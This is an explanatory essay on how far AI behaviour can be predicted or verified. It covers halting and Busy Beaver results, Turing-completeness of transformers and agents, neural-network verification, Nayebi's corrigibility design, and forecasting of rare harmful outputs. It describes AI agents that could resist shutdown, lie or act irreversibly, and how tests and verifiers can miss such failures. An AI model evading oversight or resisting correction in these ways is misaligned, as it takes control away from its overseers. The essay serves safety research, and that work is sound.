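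This result undermines the illustration, but it doesn't contradict Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem, because no finite collection of machines can be undecidable. The machines were unsettled because nobody had found the proofs yet, and once people found them, a computer could check them all in under an hour. Blanchard and colleagues also say they were lucky that no five-state machine turned out to depend on a hard open problem in mathematics.

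### What six states still resist

There are about 33 billion six-state machines to consider, and about 1,200 were still unsettled when Blanchard and colleagues wrote their paper. Running the machines helps less here, because some run for an unimaginably long time before halting. Writing the number of steps the current record-holder takes would require a tower of powers 2^2^2^... whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos.

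The best-known unsettled machine, Antihydra, calculates a sequence of numbers starting from 8. An even number x becomes 3x/2, and an odd number x becomes (3x − 1)/2, so the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40. A score starts at 0, rises by 2 for each even number and falls by 1 for each odd one. Antihydra halts exactly when the score drops below 0. Nobody knows how to prove that this never happens. The rule resembles the Collatz problem.

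A forecast is easy to make, however. If even and odd numbers came up like heads and tails, the score would rise by half a point per number on average, and the chance that a score of s ever dropped below 0 would be about 0.618^(s + 1). The score is already above a billion, so the chance of halting would be less than 1 in 10^224,000,000. Blanchard and colleagues call such conclusions "probviously" true, a mixture of "probabilistic" and "obvious". They also warn that a poor model can assign a 100% chance of halting to a machine that provably never halts. Another six-state machine has an estimated 2 in 5 chance of halting.

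Larger machines are even harder to analyse. A machine with 25 states can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. One with 748 states can search for a contradiction in the usual axioms of mathematics, so if those axioms are consistent, they can't prove the value of S(748). Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6).

A builder doesn't have to settle whether Antihydra halts, though. They can leave its rule out of any program that must stop, or include it with a counter that ends the program after a set number of steps.

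### Building AI from proven parts

Melo and colleagues apply the same idea to AI. They assume a computable "judge", a function that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. No algorithm can determine for every AI model whether all its outputs will pass, so they conclude that developers should build alignment into a system's design instead of checking for it afterwards. Developers would do this by combining parts proven to have the desired property, and only in ways that preserve it.

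Melo and colleagues' main example is halting. Each layer of a neural network does a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so a stack of layers finishes in a fixed time. A language model writes one piece of text after another until it produces an end marker, which might never come, so developers limit the length of its output. If an agent calls the model in a loop, the system is guaranteed to halt only if that loop has a limit too. They propose a counter, or some other built-in parameter, that eventually forces the whole system into a final state it can't leave. They would also like there to be few enough final states, perhaps 32, for specialists to examine each one.

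This works for halting because if each program in a sequence halts, the whole sequence halts. But harmless programs can cause harm when combined. For example, one program might summarise your private emails for you, and another might publish any text you give it. Each is harmless by itself, but if you connect them, they publish a summary of your private emails. Melo and colleagues don't list any operations that preserve alignment.

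Melo and colleagues also write that if we can decide whether a system halts, we can decide its other properties, which is true only if the possible inputs are limited. For example, a program might take a number n, run some machine for n steps, and print 7 if the machine has halted by then. This program always stops, but it prints 7 for some n if and only if the machine eventually halts, so no algorithm can determine for every such program whether it ever prints 7. If inputs have at most L bits, we can try them all, but there are about 2^L of them. Melo and colleagues give 2^80 as an example of a tractable number, which would cover inputs of up to ten characters of text.

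The same figure would be far too high as a limit on running time, because a processor that performs a billion steps a second would take about 38 million years to complete 2^80 steps. A limit on the agent also doesn't cover programs that it starts or writes for someone else to run.

Melo and colleagues' most practical suggestion is a filter, in which the judge checks each output of the model and the system returns a harmless default if the output fails. Everything the system returns then passes the judge, for any model that halts, whether or not it is built from proven parts, so the guarantee comes entirely from the judge. They acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty, and that guaranteed halting doesn't by itself make a system aligned. A judge that sees one output at a time may also miss harm that builds up over many outputs.

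Time is a bigger obstacle than memory to checking a real computer, because the step counter in the last section only doubles the memory needed. Melo and colleagues, replying to the objection that real computers are finite, instead say that checking any computer would take a much bigger one, which would need checking in turn.

### How much generality costs

Alfonseca and colleagues expected that programs simple enough to verify would be too weak to do what people want from a superintelligent machine. A theorem supports one version of this worry. If every program in a language is guaranteed to stop, no program in that language can run all the programs in it. Suppose one could. We could then write another program in the language that takes the text of any program, runs that program on its own text, and adds 1 to the result. Given its own text, this new program would have to output a number 1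 greater than its own output, which is impossible.

Restricting a language to programs that always stop loses little in practice, because the language can still contain a program that runs any other for a limited number of steps. Rocq, for example, accepts a function only if it can verify that the function always stops, yet a proof written in Rocq analyses 181 million Turing machines and runs one of them for 47 million steps.

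CSER replied that an AI needn't run arbitrary subroutines. This is a good answer for many systems, but some properties can be proved even for a system that does run arbitrary programs. seL4 is meant to run other people's programs, whatever they compute. Its developers later proved that a program can't read or change memory unless it has permission to. They didn't need to predict what the programs would do, because the property doesn't depend on it.

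The objection is stronger when the system can cause harm through actions it is permitted to take. An AI that helps fight epidemics might need to send messages, order materials and spend money. We could prove that it does nothing else, but that wouldn't show that its orders are sensible. A builder could give it fewer permissions, such as only letting it draft orders for people to approve, but that would make it slower and less useful. So a builder who wants a proof mostly has to limit what the system can do, rather than give up computing power. Someone still has to define what counts as harm for the actions that remain.

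Proofs also take a lot of work. The proof of seL4 took about ten times as long as developing the kernel, and few developers would put that much effort into ordinary software. AI systems may reduce the work, since a proof can be checked without trusting whoever found it. In an early test that Blanchard and colleagues mention, AI systems proved 58 of the first 100 lemmas in the Rocq proof for four-state machines.

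## Neural networks and AI agents as programs

People wrote Euclid's method and the seL4 kernel line by line. Most of a current AI system is instead a *neural network*, a long calculation whose constants, called *weights*, come from a training procedure that adjusts them until the results are good. Ordinary code feeds text into the network and acts on its output. The limits on prediction depend on how much of this system we count as the program. A single calculation by the network always stops, but an agent that keeps files and runs code can do whatever a general-purpose computer can.

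### One pass through a network

Most language models are *transformers*, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. These lists go through a fixed series of layers. In each layer, an operation called *attention* updates each token's list by adding a weighted average of numbers from that token and the ones before it. Tokens that score as more relevant get larger weights. A small network then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

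Melo and colleagues point out that a neural network always finishes processing a fixed number of tokens. With 10 billion weights and 1,000 tokens, this takes roughly 20 trillion multiplications and additions, whatever the text is about.

To write an answer, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until it picks an end marker or the answer reaches a maximum length. The maximum length guarantees that text generation halts too. Although the choice of tokens is usually random, each possible answer to a given prompt has an exact probability, which we can calculate by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

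Once we fix the weights and the maximum lengths of prompts and answers, every yes-or-no question about what the system can write is decidable. For example, we could find out whether any prompt could make it reveal a password by trying every prompt and following every possible answer. Rice's theorem doesn't apply, because its proof needs programs that simulate an arbitrary machine for as long as that machine runs, and this system can't do that.

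### What the proofs of Turing-completeness assume

Several papers nevertheless prove that transformers are *Turing-complete*, meaning that for every Turing machine there is a transformer that computes the same function. If the transformers people use were Turing-complete, the halting problem would apply to them.

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, gave one of the first proofs. Their transformer produces one output for each step of the Turing machine, and the output records the machine's state and the symbol it is reading. To produce the next output, the transformer does the following:

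1. A small network looks up the machine's instruction, which gives the new state, the symbol to write and the direction to move.
2. An attention layer averages all the moves so far, counting right as +1 and left as −1. This gives the machine's position on the tape, divided by the number of steps.
3. Another attention layer finds the last step at which the machine was on that square and copies the symbol it wrote there.

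The transformer doesn't need a tape, because it can compute what is on any square from the record of earlier steps. But it has to attend to the whole record, which grows with every step, and distinguish each step from all the others. After a million steps, that means distinguishing numbers as close as 1/1,000,000 and 1/999,999, and the number of digits required keeps growing with the number of steps. Pérez and colleagues therefore assume numbers of unlimited precision.

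They also explain why fixed precision isn't enough. Without position labels, attention depends only on the proportions of the tokens, so "ab" and "aabb" give the same result and the network can't tell whether the number of a's is odd or even. A fixed number of digits allows only finitely many position labels, which amounts to having a larger alphabet, so the same limitation applies. The title of the journal version, *Attention is Turing-Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021), doesn't mention the assumption of arbitrary precision.

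Other proofs store the machine's memory in the digits of a number. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag did this for an older type of network. They wrote each 1 as the digit 3 and each 0 as 1 in base 4, so the memory 1, 0, 0 became 0.311. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting 2 gives a number above 1 if the first symbol is a 1, and below 0 if it is a 0. But an ordinary 32-bit number can hold only about a dozen such symbols. Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues later proved a result for transformers by having them imitate these networks. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the precision required by their proof grows with the amount of tape the machine uses.

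Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, surveyed proofs of this kind and found that nearly all let the precision or the *context window* (the number of tokens the model can process at once) grow with the problem, and most let both grow. Two works kept the precision fixed but needed a growing window. Cui and colleagues argue that such results are about a family of ever larger models, one for each problem length. Similarly, for any decidable question there is an electronic circuit that answers it for 100-bit inputs, but 101-bit inputs need a different circuit.

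Qiao, Yu and colleagues prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) that a single transformer with fixed precision can't do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even if it writes out its working before answering. For example, it can't add up "1 + 1 + ... + 1" correctly for every number of ones, because in long enough texts the position labels repeat and small attention weights round to zero.

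Even with unlimited precision, no transformer can score the right answer to every sum above the wrong ones by a fixed margin. Qiao and colleagues show that changing one token in a text of n tokens changes the output scores of an L-layer transformer by at most C(ln n)^(L−1)/n, where C depends on the transformer. This limit shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer, but changing one digit in a sum always changes the answer. However, C could be enormous, because attention weights are exponential in the relevance scores, so the theorem may not matter at lengths that anyone uses. Whether a transformer with unlimited precision and no required margin is Turing-complete remains open.

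### Agents with files and tools

An AI *agent* runs a language model in a loop. The surrounding code, often called a *harness*, gives the model a task and reads its output. If the output contains a command, such as "open this file" or "run this program", the harness carries it out, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. Files stay on disk between rounds, so the agent's memory can be much larger than the model's context window.

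Cui and colleagues show that what such a system can compute depends more on the harness than on the model, assuming that the model and its context window are fixed and the input can have any length.

- If the harness replaces old text with a short summary whenever the window fills up, the system has a constant amount of memory. It can't check whether two texts of unlimited length are identical.
- If the text is a queue, and in each round the model reads the first few tokens, the harness deletes one and the model adds one at the end, the system has as much memory as the input is long. A window of two tokens is enough to use all of it.
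- If the model can add two tokens for each one that the harness deletes, the queue can grow without limit, and Dale Schuurmans and colleagues showed in 2024 that the system is then Turing-complete.

The system is also Turing-complete if it can read and write files on a disk with no size limit. *Neural Paging* (2026) proves this by cutting the Turing machine's tape into numbered blocks, which the agent stores outside the context window and fetches as needed. If the harness can run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete whatever model it contains.

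Qiao and colleagues build an agent from two fixed-precision transformers, a memory and a few simple tools. In each round, one transformer checks whether the Turing machine it simulates has halted, and the other works out the next step, which a tool writes into memory. They also tested agents built from three real models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions of 1 to 30 operations. The agent chose and calculated one operation at a time, and a tool copied the result into the expression. At 30 operations, the agents were 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate than the same models answering in one go. Over all lengths, GLM4.5-air was right 83% of the time as an agent and 73% of the time in one go. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training doesn't necessarily find them, so the GLM4.5-air agent still got 216 expressions wrong.

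An idealised agent with unlimited time and disk space is a general-purpose computer, so no algorithm can determine for every task whether the agent will stop. Whether it will do harm is undecidable only if its behaviour depends on what arbitrary programs do, for example if it deletes a database when someone else's program finishes.

Real agents have limits on tokens, time and disk space, which makes these questions decidable again, but the theorem on time budgets applies. A single pass through a network can't run a predictor that takes longer than the pass, but an agent with an hour to work can run a ten-minute predictor. A task could then instruct the agent to do the opposite of what the predictor outputs. So if the agent reliably follows instructions, no predictor that is right about every task can be much faster than running a copy of the agent.

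### Prompts, weights and proofs

For a language model without tools, the main obstacle to exact prediction is the number of possible prompts. With 100,000 different tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of 20 tokens and 100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000 of 1,000 tokens. A computer that had tested a billion billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10^35.

A proof can cover all inputs at once, as the proof about Euclid's method does, but for neural networks such proofs can be very hard to find. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues showed that verifying simple properties of networks made of *ReLUs* is NP-complete. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. A logic puzzle can be turned into such a network, so that verifying a property of the network settles whether the puzzle has a solution. The puzzle might have 50 true-or-false variables and 200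 conditions such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". No known algorithm solves all puzzles of this type efficiently.

The network has an input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For each input x, two ReLUs compute |2x − 1|, which reaches 1 only if x is exactly 0 or 1. For each condition, another ReLU helps to compute the smaller of 1 and a sum such as a + (1 − b) + c. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. The network outputs the sum of all 250 results, so the output can reach 250 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A method that could quickly check whether the output always stays below 250, for every such network, could therefore quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution.

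Like Astrée, verification tools start by calculating a range of possible values for each unit. If a ReLU's input might be positive or negative, the tool may have to consider the two cases separately. A network with 300 ReLUs could require checking up to 2^300 combinations, though good ranges usually rule out most of them.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the problems that seven tools tackled. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. These are some of the 25 sets of problems:

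| Network | Weights | Input numbers | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | advice follows set rules for given positions and speeds |
| Power-grid settings | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | settings violate physical limits by no more than a set tolerance |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | estimate changes little, or in the right direction, when readings change |
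| Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | label stays the same when each colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | label stays the same when one or more pixels change |

Research groups and companies proposed these problems, and a tool could leave any of them unanswered, so the table doesn't show what the tools can prove. The transformers had only two or three layers, because the team that proposed them had deliberately kept them small, and they classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Some open language models have about a trillion weights. A tool scored 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, so guessing was rarely worthwhile. The tool that came last, SobolBox, could report that a property held after searching for counterexamples and finding none, which doesn't prove that it does.

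Theoretical results are worse for transformers than for ReLU networks. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) considers simplified transformers in which attention picks out a single position instead of averaging. Deciding whether two of these transformers accept the same texts is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that an algorithm can solve with an exponential amount of memory. A hierarchy theorem proves that EXPSPACE-complete problems have no efficient algorithms, which nobody has proved for NP-complete problems. The paper also cites a 2025 result by Marco Sälzer and colleagues implying that no efficient algorithm can verify all fixed-precision transformers. For *state space models*, an alternative to transformers, *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) studies whether any input can make a given model accept, and identifies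 two restrictions, both based on practical settings, that make this question decidable.

All of these are worst-case results. The EXPSPACE proof uses transformers that contain huge counters, which training may never produce, and the paper suggests looking for classes of transformers that can't contain them. But nobody can yet show that a large trained transformer belongs to an easy class, and according to the paper, transformers remain largely out of reach of the practical tools.

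### A trilemma about certificates

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) combines several of these limits. She considers procedures that take an AI system and output either "aligned" or "unaligned". Such a procedure is *sound* if it never certifies a misaligned system, *complete* if it never rejects an aligned one, and *tractable* if it runs in time polynomial in the size of the system. She argues that a procedure can have any two of these properties but not all three.

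Agarwal's argument has two theorems. The first, the "semantic barrier", states that a sound and complete procedure can't be tractable. For ReLU networks this follows from Katz's result if P ≠ NP, and for Turing-complete systems it follows from Rice's theorem. Agarwal points out that deployed language models have fixed windows and finite precision, so only the argument from Katz's result applies to them. The second, the "statistical barrier", states that a sound and tractable procedure can't be complete, because it can try only a limited number of inputs, and an aligned system and a misaligned one might behave the same on all of them.

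The statistical barrier holds for procedures that only test the system, but Agarwal claims it for every tractable procedure, which her own example shows is too strong. The system in the example has one weight, θ, outputs 1 when its input is greater than θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. No finite set of test inputs can separate every aligned system from every misaligned one, but a procedure that reads the weight only has to compare it with 0.05. Agarwal also claims that the statistical barrier would remain even if P = NP, but in that case an efficient procedure could read the weights of a ReLU network and decide properties like Katz's without trying many inputs. The trilemma still holds, because the semantic barrier already rules out a procedure with all three features.

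Agarwal also trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. She then tried to verify this with a method that calculates the range of values the network could produce. It certified regions covering up to 49% of the square of such inputs, but was inconclusive at 64% and above. This mainly shows that the method is crude, though she presents it as confirmation of the trilemma. Each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a square into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear within each piece, so a complete method could check them all almost instantly. Exact verification becomes infeasible in much larger networks, which may have too many pieces to check.

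### Corrigible agents and a finite horizon

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) studies corrigibility, a more specific property than alignment. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down, does not interfere with its off switch, and creates only agents that are also corrigible. Nayebi's design gives an agent five separate goals: deferring to people, preserving their access to the switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights on these goals are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a violation of the safety goals.

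Nayebi proves that an agent that follows this design exactly is corrigible in a simple one-round game. For an agent that has learned the goals imperfectly and plays T rounds, the paper gives an upper limit on the probability that it acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. The limit is proportional to the size of the errors in the learned goals, but it also grows with T. If each round counts 1% less than the one before, one factor in the limit is about 10 for ten rounds and more than two million for a thousand rounds. For a long-running agent, the errors would have to be extremely small for the limit to be useful.

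Nayebi then considers agents whose code an attacker has changed. No algorithm can determine for every such agent whether it will ever violate corrigibility. The proof is essentially the same as the one for HaltHarm. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict themselves to agents that are easy to verify, and instead proposes checking behaviour over a limited number of steps, H. Nayebi claims that an algorithm that makes random choices can then decide in polynomial time whether an agent is safe, and that the developer can convince an outside auditor of the result without revealing the weights.

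This claim seems to need a qualification, because the paper defines "safe" as a probability of exactly zero that the agent misbehaves within H steps. Running the agent many times would reveal a probability of 1%, but not one of 10^−30. An agent could also toss 100 coins and misbehave only if the results solved a logic puzzle like the one above. Deciding whether the probability is exactly zero would then mean deciding whether the puzzle has a solution, and nobody expects an efficient algorithm for that. A short check can establish only that misbehaviour is rarer than some chosen rate, which is still useful.

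The check also requires a program for the agent's environment as part of its input. Somebody can write that program for a game with fixed rules, but for an agent that sends emails and places orders, the program would have to predict how people and markets respond.

### Harm and the outside world

The theorems above all start from an exactly defined property. "The label stays the same when each colour value changes by up to 1/255" is exact because it is about the numbers that go into and come out of the network. "Does no harm" has no agreed definition in general, although some narrow parts of the problem do, such as the maximum dose of a drug. A surgeon, for example, harms a patient in order to cure them. A true report can ruin an innocent person's business, and withholding it might hurt customers. Whether an act caused harm also depends on what would have happened otherwise, which people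 disagree about.

A formal property can also differ from what people meant by it. For example, a proof that small changes to colour values don't affect a classifier's output doesn't cover a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. More generally, Agarwal argues that a guarantee is useful only if the verified property represents the requirement.

The second difficulty is that an action's effects depend on more than the program. Suppose two copies of an agent receive the same messages and send the same replies, but one is connected to a test version of a bank and the other to the real bank. Only the second copy moves any money. No analysis of the agent's text can tell the copies apart, because their texts are identical. "Never moves a customer's money without permission" is therefore not a behavioural property in Rice's sense, and a proof about it would have to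 cover the bank as well.

A proof about a computer program depends on assumptions about the computer that runs it. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip can change bits in neighbouring rows. Attackers later used this effect, known as Rowhammer, to alter memory their programs had no permission to access. A proof that a kernel keeps programs apart does not cover such attacks unless it includes a model of how the chip can fail.

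No theorem makes these two problems unsolvable, but a better predictor doesn't solve them. Even with a perfect predictor of an agent's outputs, someone would still have to work out which outputs are harmful.

### Guarantees that depend on a model

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed an answer in their 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They want AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of a given kind of accident. This requires three parts:

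- a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what the modellers are unsure about;
- a *safety specification*, which states which outcomes in the model are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces evidence that people can check, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification in the model.

For an AI system that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, the world model would contain the physics of the network and the probabilities of changes in demand and equipment failures. The specification would require voltages to stay within certain limits, and the verifier might then prove that the chance of leaving them is below one in a million a year. This doesn't require a general definition of harm. The verifier may not need to analyse the neural network either. It could check each plan the system proposes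 and switch to a simple backup controller if it can't find a proof.

The proposal fits what verification can do today better than a general test for safe AI would. Developers choose which systems and properties to verify, as the builders of seL4 did, and the verifier can abstain. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded a £59 million programme on it, Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led. AI systems have become much better at finding proofs since 2024, but building models of the world has been harder to speed up, because a proof checker can't be used to test whether they are accurate.

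In the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols and apply to the physical world only as far as a model is accurate. Models of simple machines are good. But guaranteeing that an AI system won't help to create a dangerous virus would require a far more detailed model of human biology than any we have, along with measurements of the starting conditions that nobody could make. Dickson concludes that formal verification won't provide strong guarantees against the threats people worry about most.

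Agarwal has a related objection to guarantees that cover only a limited range of inputs. Ensuring that the range includes the inputs the system will receive in use can be harder than the verification itself.

Supporters can reply that engineers already rely on models for bridges and aircraft, and that Dalrymple and colleagues describe guarantees relative to a model, not certainty about the world. This is fair, but it means that the guarantee depends on how accurate the model is. If a proof shows that an accident has a one-in-a-million probability according to the model, and there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, then we can conclude only that the real probability is at most about 1%. A more careful proof wouldn't lower that limit. That would require a better model or better evidence that the present one is right.

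Errors in the model can be more dangerous when an AI system searches for plans. Of the thousands of plans that a verifier would accept, one may do best on the task because the model is wrong about something. Pérez-Acle's 8-step test could become unreliable in a similar way once a developer used it to choose programs. A bridge's designers may also forget some loads, but the bridge doesn't search for them. The danger is smaller if the system has few possible actions and well-understood surroundings, as with the grid controller, and if it hands over to a backup when measurements stop matching the model.

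How much the approach can achieve therefore depends on how many useful tasks have good models. A guarantee of this type looks realistic for a controller with a handful of settings. For a general-purpose agent that writes to strangers and runs their code, nobody has a model of its surroundings from which to calculate the probability that it does serious harm. A proof could still show that the agent has no access to the payment system, and Dalrymple's verifier could still check some of its actions one at a time.

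## Forecasting AI behaviour from tests and estimates

Nobody can calculate how often a general-purpose agent will do serious harm, but people can run it many times and count its failures. The count estimates the failure rate only for runs like the ones in the test, and it can't prove whether any particular run will fail.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, independently of other uses. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 1,000, the system has about a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests and a 5% chance of passing 3,000. So if a system passes 3,000 tests, either its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 or it passed despite having at most a 5% chance of doing so.

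To get a general rule, we find the failure rate p at which n independent trials would have a 5% chance of producing no failures, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), so pn is about ln 20, or very nearly 3. This gives the *rule of three*, which puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure.

After 10,000 clean runs, the limit is 3 in 10,000, so a system used a billion times could still fail about 300,000 times. Lowering the limit to one failure in a billion uses would take 3 billion clean runs. The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero, but a clean test can't show whether the rate is zero or just low.

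The trials must be independent. If testers run 100 prompts 100 times each, they have 10,000 runs but only 100 independent prompts. If some prompts cause a failure every time, a test with no failures shows only that such prompts make up less than about 3% of the source the test prompts were drawn from.

The 95% figure also holds only if the test is planned and run just once. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a system, each with a failure rate of exactly 3 in 10,000, and runs 10,000 tests on each. About five versions will pass every test by luck, and a developer who releases one of them has learned nothing about its failure rate.

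Earlier we saw that no algorithm can estimate every program's probability of harm with an error of less than one half. Counting failures in trials doesn't contradict this, because each trial has a time limit. The count leaves out failures that happen after a trial ends and failures that the tester doesn't recognise.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A test that records only "failed" or "didn't fail" doesn't show how close the system came to failing. A language model usually picks its tokens at random, so a prompt that it refuses 999 times may get a harmful answer the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the probability that a prompt produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Two prompts that a model has always refused might have elicitation probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a trillion. For a specific piece of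 harmful text, we can calculate this probability from the probabilities the model assigns to the text's tokens.

Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability in a sample of prompts grows in a regular way as the sample gets larger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10^−8 and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in sample size, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of 10^−2, and the worst of 100,000 will have a probability of 10^−1. A danger that looks negligible in a test of 100 prompts can therefore be serious in a deployment of 100,000.

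The reason comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score. Under the Gumbel pattern, the plot becomes a straight line at high scores. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to untested sample sizes.

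To check the method, they generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking for instructions to make it. The prompts were written by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that always tries to help. For four models, they then used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and this rose to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they make a system look safer than it is.

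A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the rule of three is much less informative here. After 900 clean prompts, it limits the share of bad prompts to about 1 in 300, which would still allow 300 bad prompts among 90,000. But the extrapolation needs stronger assumptions. The prompts in use must come from the same source as the test prompts, and the line must stay straight beyond the data. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, a few unusual prompts can change the forecast a lot.

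### Probabilities too small to count

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating rare events against measured probabilities. The task was to estimate how often each of three small transformers, given random strings of text, would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured by running each model on 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, so simple counting would nearly always give zero, and a count of zero can't be used to tell a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20.

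Importance sampling methods draw inputs from an altered source in which the rare event is more common, then correct for the alteration. Suppose a model fails only when its input contains a word that appears in one of every million inputs. We can sample from a source in which the word appears in half of the inputs, and count each failure as 1/500,000 of a failure. The hard part is finding which inputs to favour. To do this, Wu and Hilton's methods calculate which tokens push the model towards the target output.

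The other family of methods uses the numbers inside the model. The best method in this family records the model's internal state just before the output for each of n random inputs, and splits each state into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then combines every first part with every second part, so that about 65,000 states give 4.3 billion combinations, and counts how many would produce the target token. This works well if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

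Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the recombination method, and both beat simple counting. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the rare event, which is sometimes infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a scrambled 256-bit summary. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, but it's easy to estimate that a random input has about a 1 in 2^256 chance of producing it.

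These experiments are still far from forecasting harm. The models had at most four layers, each input was a string of independently chosen tokens, and the behaviour being predicted was a single output token, which a developer could filter out. Wu and Hilton point out that the behaviours people worry about probably involve long texts or actions in the world.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that some methods return an estimate of exactly zero, which gets an infinitely bad score under the rule that Wu and Hilton used. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody knows in real use. Parulekar and Liu propose a rule whose scores stay finite.

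They also propose an estimator that divides the rare event into stages. If one in ten internal states passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a higher one, and so on, six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million, and each stage needs only a modest sample. In the one-layer and four-layer models, this method beat recombination when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate.

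### Estimating from the weights

Wu and Hilton work at the Alignment Research Center, which aims to estimate what a network will do without running it. Its approach relies on treating two quantities as independent until someone gives a reason not to, an idea from Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), *Formalizing the presumption of independence*.

Mathematicians often reason like this about primes. Near one billion, about one number in 21 is prime. If the chances for n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime for about one n in 429. But if n is a large prime, it is odd, so n + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Similar corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on bring the estimate to about one in 325, which is close to actual counts. The same reasoning implies that there are infinitely many such pairs, so the program in the first section that prints a digit for each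 pair should go on printing for ever. Nobody has proved this, and a new argument could change the estimate.

Christiano and colleagues call an algorithm that reasons in this way a *heuristic estimator*. They list properties that a good one should have and report that no existing candidate has them all. Logical induction also assigns probabilities to unproved claims, but it divides its computation among all claims. A heuristic estimator would instead take arguments about one quantity and revise its estimate as more arguments came in.

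*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that alternate between weighted sums and a function such as a ReLU. The weights are random but known, the inputs are drawn at random from a bell curve, and the task is to estimate the network's average output. The obvious method is to run the network on many inputs and average the results.

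Their algorithm instead carries a description of the possible values through the network:

1. It starts with the distribution of the inputs, which is known exactly.
2. At each weighted sum, it calculates the averages and correlations of the results from those of the numbers going in.
3. At each ReLU, it uses an approximation to do the same.
4. At the last layer, it reads off the average output.

For more accuracy, the algorithm also tracks relations among three or four values at once, which measure how far the values depart from a bell curve. Its estimates resemble the ranges that verification tools calculate, but those ranges are guaranteed to contain every possible value, while the estimates may be too high or too low.

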